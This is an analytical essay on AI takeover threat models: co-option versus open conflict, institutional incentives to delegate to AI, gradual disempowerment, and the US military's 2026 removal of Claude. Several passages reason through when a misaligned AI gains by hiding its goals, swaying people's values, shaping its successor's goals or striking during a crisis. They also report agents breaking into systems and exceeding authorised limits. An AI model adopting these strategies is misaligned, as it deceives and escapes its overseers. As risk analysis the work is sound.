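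Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could, even if AI became better at every task. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may hire a slower accountant to prepare her tax return, because her time is worth more elsewhere. Similarly, an AI system might pay people to maintain its servers while it worked on something more valuable. Trade would fail if people used up energy or other resources that were worth more to the system than their work. A very powerful system might also lose almost nothing by attacking, and it could have bought that power with money it earned under its new rights. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on buying weapons or on improving its own abilities without human oversight.

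Rights would change several terms in the rule in favour of waiting. The system would have more to gain from taking part, a better chance of surviving, and something to lose. But a system with property might also wait so that it could use the property to improve its chance of winning a later fight. From outside, this system would look the same as one that stays peaceful because trade is profitable.

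The assumption that each side acts as one player is harder to defend for people than for AI. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies of the first advanced system might share goals and coordinate, and that scholars of war routinely treat whole states as single actors. They add that a company which shuts down a misaligned system keeps the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. One company might therefore start a conflict that humanity as a whole would rather avoid. A single reckless AI system could also start a conflict, and thousands of others with profitable contracts might then help people stop it. Copies of one model won't necessarily cooperate either, since some have attacked each other in an experiment. With many players, fights would probably be more frequent but less likely to be decisive.

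Dependence could prevent conflict without any new law. If a successful attack would destroy so much useful work that the attacker's payoff fell from 5,000 to 2,500, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone. But the dependence has to be mutual. If AI systems need people to run power stations, while people could manage well without AI, people still gain by attacking, and the systems have to attack because they expect this. Open conflict is therefore less likely when an institution would struggle to remove an AI system, but that difficulty also gives the system its power.

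### Spreading unusual values openly

A system that is too weak to seize control, and unlikely to become strong enough, may do better to influence what people value than to wait or fight. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace points out that people's tastes and customs change all the time, and that anyone can try to influence them. She imagines a new being that wants things near the letter X to have red vertical stripes. It could design an appealing flag with an X and stripes, or invent an emoji and use it in a way that others copy. A system that talks to billions of people every day could take its values for granted in conversation, or imply that admired people hold them.

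Grace argues that control comes in degrees. Taking over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future, so a small but likely gain can beat a tiny chance of getting everything. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of success if it fights today. Under the rule, fighting is worth 1% of complete control, even if the system has nothing to lose. Lasting influence equal to 2% of complete control is worth twice as much. This influence would also survive the system's replacement, because people who have come to like stripes would still like them after the chatbot is retrained.

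If Grace is right, people should expect fewer AI systems to hide their goals and more to promote them, which would be easier to notice. But people's values might also change a great deal before any system could take over the world. She thinks that at worst people could lose almost everything they value this way. She allows that the effects might be harmless, for instance if people went on enjoying their conversations while their symbols slowly came to satisfy an AI system's odd preferences. She says she hasn't thought the argument through at length.

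An AI system that openly promotes its own values takes a risk that a human writer doesn't, because its developer can retrain it. A developer that caught its chatbot promoting a taste for stripes would probably do so, while a blogger with the same taste faces no such threat. Open persuasion is therefore safest for the system when its values seem harmless or its influence is so slight that nobody objects. A system that wanted to stop people from correcting it could hardly campaign for that openly. It might get further by drafting a ministry's policy papers, where it could give a respectable reason for each recommendation.

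### Waiting inside, then striking

Many accounts of AI takeover include both routes, usually with the quiet one first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes four phases. In the first, researchers build a system that depends on them to improve it. In the second, the system becomes better than they are at designing AI and rapidly improves itself. In the third, it prepares in secret, and in the fourth, it acts openly once it is strong enough that secrecy no longer helps. Bostrom calls the change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". A weak system has reason to behave well whether its goals are good or bad, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of its goals.

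A system preparing in secret could take either route. In Bostrom's account, the system might persuade its guards to give it more access, or break out through a security flaw. It gets so far ahead of everyone else that it has little need to gain power through human institutions, and it waits until it is almost certain to succeed.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) does not depend on such a leap. Its first part describes a slow catastrophe in which AI makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. A police force might reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer. In the second part, AI systems that seek influence break away in a crisis. Training could produce such systems by accident and then favour them, because behaving well is a good way for them to gain influence.

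A crisis can lead a system to fight even if nobody threatens to replace it. In the secure position above, fighting today was worth −8 and waiting was worth 17. If a war distracted the ministry's security staff and raised the chance of success today from 10% to 40%, fighting would be worth 28. The system would attack because the opportunity might not last. Once a few systems had attacked, the confusion could improve the chances of others, so a crisis might lead many systems to attack even if they had never communicated.

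People might not see a takeover coming. In a recorded talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explains that a world with many AI systems could become hard for humans to understand, because the systems would be fast and would have seen far more data about their own fields than any person has. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand its job well themselves. Christiano expects that AI could take over this task too, and then even the people who deploy a system might not know in detail what it does.

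*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an AI system that wins trust before it attacks. A fictional American company uses an AI system, Agent-4, for most of its research. Staff find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. In one of two endings, the company keeps using it because its leaders fear losing their lead over China. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and then the government, which deploys it widely, including in the armed forces. The AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030, once robots can do the work people used to do.

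Agent-4's position shows that whether a system waits or fights can depend heavily on who trains its successor. Replacement is a threat only if the successor will have different goals. If the system can choose those goals, s rises from 0.3 to perhaps 0.95, and waiting is worth 43 instead of 17. A developer that lets its AI build the next version may therefore remove the system's reason to fight early and give it a much better chance of success later. The scenario is fictional, and it requires Agent-4 to hide its influence on Agent-5 from everyone whose job is to check for it.

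In a world with several powerful AI systems, there may never be an open attack. Systems from different companies, each with slightly different values, could run most of the economy and still find it useful to keep existing laws, since none could be sure of defeating the others. People might then live under those laws with little say in anything important. Kokotajlo has put the chance of this working out at only about 5%. The systems might instead agree to leave people out. A minority's best protection is other groups' fear that they could be next, but AI systems may see so little resemblance between themselves and people that an attack on humans wouldn't worry them.

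### Attacks that lead institutions to adopt more AI

Confrontation can also come first and lead to co-option, as it does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable. A cyberattack could have a similar effect on a single institution. Suppose an AI model attacks a benefits agency's network and changes its methods every few minutes. The agency's security staff can't keep up, so the director buys a system that can. Defending a network requires very wide access, and her lawyers and engineers would normally spend months reviewing such a purchase, but this time they finish over a weekend. When the attack ends, she keeps the system in case another one follows.

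The attack could make AI more powerful inside the agency even if it failed. If the attacker and the defensive system happened to share goals, the attacker could lose and still help the defensive system. In the secure position described earlier, raising the later chance of success from 50% to 60% would be worth a modest 3.6. A system would lose much more if investigators found the connection and the agency removed both systems, so deliberately planning such an attack is riskier than simply being useful.

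This sequence can occur without anyone planning it, because criminals and hostile governments already give institutions reasons to strengthen their defences. People will accept help from a power they distrust if they face a more immediate enemy. In North America, native leaders who were losing a conflict sometimes offered the British a foothold in return for military aid, and their rivals then turned to the French, even though many of them understood that Europeans threatened their independence. Two rival states could similarly bring AI into their armed forces because each saw the other doing so.

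An attack could also turn an institution against AI. The agency's director might disconnect all its AI systems, particularly if the attacker came from one of its vendors. She could disconnect a system that drafts letters fairly easily, but the one that defends the network would be much harder to remove unless her staff could do that job themselves. The agency might therefore ban AI from deciding claims while still letting another AI system guard the network and control who can log in.

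## Which route do the incentives of firms, agencies and militaries favour?

Organisations mostly want money, autonomy and a secure future, so they have reason to give more access to an AI system that helps them get these things and to resist one that competes for them. This favours co-option, because the institutions themselves would do much to make an AI system powerful. How much depends on who gains when an institution hands work over to AI, who suffers if it goes wrong, and how strongly others resist.

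### Budgets, autonomy and survival

The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to enlarge their agency's budget because a bigger one tends to bring better pay, more prestige and more jobs to hand out. An agency is often the only supplier of its service and knows its costs better than the legislature that funds it, so it can make the legislature an all-or-nothing offer.

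Suppose a legislature values the first food-safety inspection of the year at £100, and the value of an additional inspection falls by £2 with every thousand bought. Each inspection costs £60. The legislature would do best to buy 20,000, because each one after that would be worth less than it costs. The agency instead offers 40,000 inspections for £2.4 million, or none. That is exactly what 40,000 are worth to the legislature, so it has no reason to refuse, and the agency ends up twice as large as it should be. If AI then cuts the cost of an inspection to £50, the agency can offer 50,000 for £2.5 million. Its budget grows even though each inspection is cheaper, so officials who want larger budgets would welcome AI as a way to do more.

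The evidence that officials maximise their budgets is mixed, and Niskanen later put more weight on the part they can spend freely. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often care more about autonomy than about their budgets, and sometimes turn down tasks that would bring in money. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug investigations, which would have exposed its agents to bribery.

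In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied reasoning much like Emerson's to whole organisations. They argued that organisations need resources to survive, so managers try to limit the influence of anyone who controls those resources. Managers may find a second supplier, merge with the first, or give it a seat on the board. This implies some resistance to co-option, since a ministry that noticed its growing dependence on one AI system should try to reduce it, though the easiest way to do that is to buy another AI system.

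Even so, an organisation is not a single agent that maximises power, because its owners, managers and staff want different things. A department head may fight another department harder than any foreign competitor. Firms can look more single-minded than they are because those that fail to bring in money go out of business. Agencies rarely disappear, so their officials are freer to avoid conflict and extra work. Because of internal divisions, an organisation can also give away power that most of its members want to keep, as long as whoever makes the decision benefits.

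### Access for helpers, resistance to rivals

Suppose the head of a claims division can let an AI system approve payments without a human signature. This would save her division £500,000 a year. It would also create a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs £50 million in wrong payments, lawsuits and hardship, which is an expected loss of £1 million a year. The change is a bad bargain overall. But if most of the loss would fall on claimants and other departments, and only a fifth on her division, her division's expected loss is £200,000 and she gains by agreeing. In general, she gains whenever

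saving > chance of failure × cost of failure × share of the cost that her division bears

With these numbers, she would refuse only if her division bore more than half the cost.

Suppose that an outside company run by AI agents offers to take over the division's work. She would lose her budget and staff at once, so she would oppose the offer even if claimants would be better off. Institutions could therefore respond very differently to two systems that posed the same danger to the public, depending on whether each arrived as a tool or a competitor.

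The contrast has exceptions. A manager whose status depends on having 200 staff may obstruct useful software that would replace them. Conversely, the customers of an AI-run haulage company would help it grow, because they want cheap transport and have no reason to protect other hauliers. Resistance to market rivalry comes mainly from competitors and the governments they can persuade, whereas almost everyone has reason to resist theft and sabotage.

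### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues base their case for gradual disempowerment on ordinary incentives. They first claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms depend on people to make things and to buy them. States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies.

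If AI replaced most of this work, both kinds of influence would weaken. Strikers would have no leverage over an employer that didn't need them, and people without wages would have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their populations. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily, so it doesn't show that a state would stay responsive if it stopped needing them.

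AI could also make harmful incentives more effective. A company that profits from compulsive gambling already has reason to find vulnerable customers, and AI would help it find more of them. Problems in one part of society could spread to others, for instance when companies use their profits to lobby against regulation. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supported everyone who had lost their job, people would depend heavily on the state instead of on employers, and the state would need them less than before.

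Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might eventually struggle to secure food and shelter. They think aligning individual AI systems with their developers' intentions would not prevent this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but would add the premise that owners who insist on supervising their AI systems will lose to those who don't, which also appears in MIRI's essay. Without this premise, a critic could reply that people will keep control of the AI systems they own.

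The step from institutions not needing people's work to institutions no longer serving people is the hardest to test, because no society has ever done without human work. Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously, because they vote and the law protects their pensions. But the people who staff those governments have parents and expect to grow old themselves. This suggests that rights can long outlast economic usefulness while humans run the institutions that enforce them, but it is much weaker evidence about a state whose offices, courts and police have few human staff.

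Kulveit and colleagues also discuss ways to limit AI's influence, such as compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and restrictions on what AI systems can own. They expect most of these to be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind countries that don't. Mowshowitz doubts oversight would do much if the overseers knew they couldn't judge the decisions and might lose their jobs for causing delays.

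### Companies that nobody steers

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story about how competition could have this effect among firms. Software companies develop an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it pull ahead, so the others follow. Soon, mostly automated firms in mining, construction, property and manufacturing are trading with each other so quickly that they no longer need human-run companies. Critch calls this network the "production web".

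Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing. Courts can't easily find that anyone has been harmed, because the firms sell people excellent goods very cheaply. Even the firms' boards become unsure whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms' output and the factories are well defended. The firms eventually use up land, water and air that people need to survive.

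Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Countries with looser rules attract more of these firms and prosper, while strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way because competition replaces any participant who holds back. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, led by whoever is at the front. Persuading a single company to behave better may therefore achieve little, and Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure itself.

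The story leaves a gap, however. If each firm's AI did what its shareholders wanted, the firm would presumably keep paying them, and they could buy food and clean water. Critch partly fills this gap by supposing that the systems' real objectives are opaque products of training, but then the trouble comes from misaligned systems as well as from competition. Reduced supervision could also fill it. Suppose every board checks its AI chief executive's plans weekly, and each check delays hundreds of deals. One board switches to monthly checks to gain an advantage, and the others copy it. Every board might prefer that all of them kept the weekly checks, but a board that kept them alone would be at a disadvantage, and competition law may stop the boards from agreeing to slow down together.

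How much this matters depends on how much growth a firm loses by keeping people in charge. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9% because it checks its AI carefully. After 50 years, the careless firm is only about 1.6 times as large, and the careful one is still a serious competitor. If the checks cut growth to 5%, the careless firm is about ten times as large. Critch's story is least persuasive where customers pay for reliability.

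### Firms

Managers and shareholders gain first when a firm delegates work to AI, while employees and customers bear much of the risk. Kulveit and colleagues list several reasons firms would replace people with AI even if it were only slightly better. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing, whereas a new expert needs years of training. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but face few equivalents for software. And firms may stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over. An accountancy firm that stops hiring trainees in 2026 because it expects better software in 2031 will depend on that software even if it disappoints.

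The measured share of firms using AI depends largely on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). On the broader question, between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). They seem to have followed through on those plans. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6% using AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

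Most businesses are small, so these figures understate how many people work in firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The programmer Simon Willison charted the results by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), using averages over six surveys.

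Surveys of other groups give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census data with a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in its training programme (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

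| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | US businesses using AI in any function, early autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
| Willison | The same, for firms with 20 to 49 employees | 23.8% |
| Willison | The same, for firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% |
| Allen | Individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | About 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms that actively use AI, according to their executives | 69% |
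| The Tribune | Small businesses from Goldman Sachs's programme that use AI | 86% |
| The Tribune | Those that have fully integrated it into their core operations | 15% |

The last two rows show why adoption is a poor measure of power. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as an adopter, even though the chatbot makes no decisions. The executives who reported their own AI use to Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce. Most of these firms could probably stop using AI without much trouble.

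Agents are a better indicator, because they carry out tasks as well as giving advice. The consultancy McKinsey found in 2026 that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Large firms are therefore handing over more work, although only 37% of all respondents reported that AI had improved earnings before interest and tax. These firms may fear falling behind, or they may be running inexpensive experiments that they will drop if the returns are poor.

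Evidence about supervision is mixed. Fullstory, which sells software for analysing customer behaviour, reports that 56% of professionals at mid-sized companies say AI has greatly increased the time they spend reviewing work, which suggests they don't trust it blindly. But the extra time also gives managers a reason to cut back on reviewing, and in the Goldman Sachs survey about 74% of owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it. The share using AI for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, so AI is moving closer to important decisions.

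In a US Chamber of Commerce survey, 78% of small businesses that used AI said limits on access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. The Chamber lobbies for business, and owners who dislike regulation have an incentive to answer this way. Even if these owners exaggerate, their answers show that AI users can become a political group that opposes restrictions.

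AI developers have gone furthest in delegating their own work to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure, so it needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, a firm that understands the risks unusually well has delegated work much faster than most of its customers.

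### Agencies

An agency has no competitor to fear, so it has less reason to hurry, but it may still want AI to clear a backlog, carry out policy more consistently or save money. Kulveit and colleagues add that political leaders may value control. Human officials can take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse on principle to carry out a policy. An AI system wouldn't do these things as long as the leaders could control it. A minister frustrated by disobedient staff could therefore favour AI because it wouldn't refuse orders, even though the ability of human staff to refuse is a safeguard.

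The risk often falls on people with little power over the agency. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI, sent welfare recipients demands for money that many of them didn't owe. It estimated their fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, which gave wrong results for people with irregular work. The government saved staff time, while recipients had to find old payslips to show they didn't owe the money. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund more than A$700 million.

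Courts can stop an automated system, as Robodebt shows, but they may take years. Agencies also face other checks that firms mostly lack, including auditors, public tenders, freedom-of-information laws and unions with legal protection. Officials have their own reasons to delay adoption too. In Niskanen's terms, they welcome AI that lets an agency do more but see a threat in AI that lets the legislature cut the agency's budget. An agency is therefore likely to add AI to its existing work before it replaces staff, unless a budget crisis forces it to do both at once.

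### Militaries

Commanders gain speed and information from AI, and in a war they may think they can't wait for more tests. Soldiers and civilians bear most of the risk. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine these incentives in civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts where great powers don't fight each other directly. They think such conflicts could make loss of control more likely, though they call this the most speculative part of their work. This would require the states and armed groups involved to obtain highly capable AI.

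Conflict could help a misaligned system in several ways. It could encourage armies to deploy AI before anyone has tested it properly, and to widen its permissions. In a long civil war, officials die, flee or join the army, and a government might use AI to do their jobs. It would then have few people left who could supervise the system. If something went wrong, outsiders might not hear about it, might not be able to tell whether AI was responsible, and might have no safe way to reach the computers and switch them off.

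Kempkey and colleagues also give reasons to expect the opposite. Armies may become more cautious in war, because an unreliable system can lose a battle. Safer systems may perform just as well, in which case nobody would have to choose between safety and speed. AI could also strengthen weak institutions by keeping better records, improving coordination and reducing corruption. They think this depends on whether AI helps human supervisors or replaces them.

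The case for caution is more convincing for weapons than for office work. If a drone attacks its own side, everyone involved will notice, and the commander may ground the rest. If a system that allocates spare parts gradually becomes the only usable record of what the army owns, there is no comparable incident to prompt a response. AI may therefore gain more lasting power over an army through supply, personnel and planning than through weapons. The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude, for example, came after parts of the US military had begun to rely on it.

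Rulers have a further incentive to replace soldiers with AI systems, because soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that divide their armed forces to prevent coups might prefer machines that don't recruit others to join one. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers' ability to refuse is also a check on the government. A ruler who replaced his soldiers would have to trust the AI system and its vendor instead. Ambitious generals have good reason to oppose the change, and they may be strong enough to stop it.

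### Opposition and delay

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which AI's influence could reinforce itself, but in his view they ignore negative feedback, in which the spread of AI provokes resistance that slows it. People who experience a technology also interpret it, blame someone for its effects and organise.

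The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. Jedlička regards today's strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI training data as early signs of similar resistance. He also notes that AI threatens the jobs of many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers displaced in the past. People whose income depends on AI could form an opposing bloc, and the two sides might clash openly. He thinks a uniform global slide into disempowerment is unlikely because institutions in the United States, the European Union and China differ so much.

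He also suggests that fear of powerful AI could transform society before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress changes the world beyond recognition. If enough people believe that AI is about to take control, they may elect governments that stop it, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

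Resistance has often changed how employers use a technology without stopping it. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the mills kept their machines. The Writers Guild of America did better with a 148-day strike in 2023. Its new contract bars film and television companies from forcing writers to use AI, but lets writers use it with the company's consent. The writers succeeded partly because studios still needed them. That supports Jedlička's view for the near future, but it also fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people lose leverage once institutions can manage without their work.

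Jedlička doesn't predict which side would win. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment could continue for years before unrest suddenly broke out. Open conflict could also speed up co-option, because a government facing riots or strikes has more reason to automate its police and public services. His criticism weakens the idea of a smooth decline more than the claim that institutions have incentives to delegate.

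Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to doubt rapid change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from how quickly organisations change to use it. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a central steam engine became profitable only after owners redesigned buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and expect people to do more to direct and supervise it.

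The figures on profits and productivity so far support the prediction of slow adoption. The rapid growth of agents at large firms counts somewhat against it, as does the fact that software needs fewer new buildings than electric motors did. But slow adoption only delays co-option unless it leads institutions to build in safeguards. A hospital that takes 20 years to hand its scheduling to AI may end up just as dependent as one that takes two, although it has far more time to notice the dependence and keep an alternative.

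Law can change the incentives directly. In the earlier example, the head of the claims division accepted a bad bargain because her division would bear only a fifth of the cost of a failure. If courts made the division pay the whole amount, its expected loss would rise from £200,000 to £1 million a year, and the saving of £500,000 would no longer justify the risk. Insurers can have the same effect by charging more for systems that act without approval. The penalty can be severe. After one of Cruise's self-driving cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

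Liability works best when a failure is sudden and has an obvious victim. Nobody can sue an agency for letting its staff forget how to do their jobs, or for letting software draft the options its director chooses from. Audit rules could address these problems by requiring an agency to show that it can still work without its AI system. An audit that checks only whether the system's decisions are accurate and fair could instead make managers more willing to delegate.

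### The pauses of 2026

AI developers held back training and releases several times in 2026, which suggests that competition doesn't always prevent restraint. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

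OpenAI went further in September. The Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding a finished product is expensive, so these decisions are better evidence of restraint than a promise.

The delays are weaker evidence that companies will act against their own interests. A developer whose software breaks into other companies can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, and a short pause may harm it less than another incident. When OpenAI and Anthropic gave a length for their delays, it was a matter of weeks, and by December AISI had tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Earlier in the year, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it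 lacked adequate safeguards. Restraint seems easiest when the danger is recent and public and the delay is short.

These pauses also followed behaviour that resembled confrontation, such as breaking into computers or exceeding authorised limits. None was a response to staff relying too heavily on AI. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. But Anthropic unilaterally adopted only one of his proposals, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It did not commit to reducing the share of its research that Claude leads.

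## How hard is it to remove an AI system that people rely on?

In 2026 the US military took seven to eight months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, although military leaders had told staff to remove it within six months. Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over contract terms, and Claude took no part in the dispute. The case is still probably the best public evidence of how hard it is to remove an AI system that an institution relies on, because much of the work is the same whatever the reason for removal.

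### From contract to blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 (neither side disputed this date in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Late that year Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's rules for classified networks. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Military Times dates Claude's rapid spread through the military from this contract, but classified use had started months earlier. Staff came to use Claude to help select targets, plan operations, search large datasets and write software.

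Anthropic's terms had always barred two military uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while discussing a new military platform called GenAI.mil with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate.

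The Pentagon held that military leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Thayer (2026) defends a version of this view for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. If a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on, commanders can't be sure how they will be able to use it.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

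Reports date the designation differently because it happened in stages. President Trump and Hegseth announced it on social media on 27 February, Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The six months that Trump and Hegseth had announced ended on 27 August, and the 180 days ended on 1 September.

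### The phase-out

Civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking staff what work depended on it. Any organization can block access quickly, and it's unclear how much civilian work suffered.

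Removing Claude was a bigger job for the military. Someone close to Palantir, the defence-technology company that hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. But the replacement has to pass a security review before it can handle classified data, and programmers then have to rebuild the workflows, or automated series of tasks, that they designed around the old model. Palantir would have to rewrite parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and help with weapons targeting, because it contained many workflows that programmers had built with Anthropic's coding tool.

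Users also have to learn where the new model goes wrong. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies people's tendency to delegate too much to machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Many users didn't want to switch. In March an IT contractor told Military Times that the Pentagon's career technology staff "hate this move" because they had only just got people comfortable with AI. The contractor thought Claude was the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Some staff delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Others obeyed at once. "No one wants to end their career over this," one official said. Some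 of those who stopped using Claude went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

The Pentagon was also fighting a war with Iran, and it kept using Claude to support operations after blacklisting Anthropic. On 10 September, nine days after the 180-day period ended, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude. He said that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

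In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The BBC's sources, however, said that Claude was still present in Maven. That would contradict Michael's account, and outsiders can't inspect a classified system to check who is right. Michael himself did not rule out all use. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The safest conclusion is that the Pentagon had moved nearly all of its classified work off Claude by October, and that some use may have continued.

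### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the blacklist in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. A week later, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was standing by its decision, although the administration was divided over Anthropic.

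In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation because it didn't want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, a ruling that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

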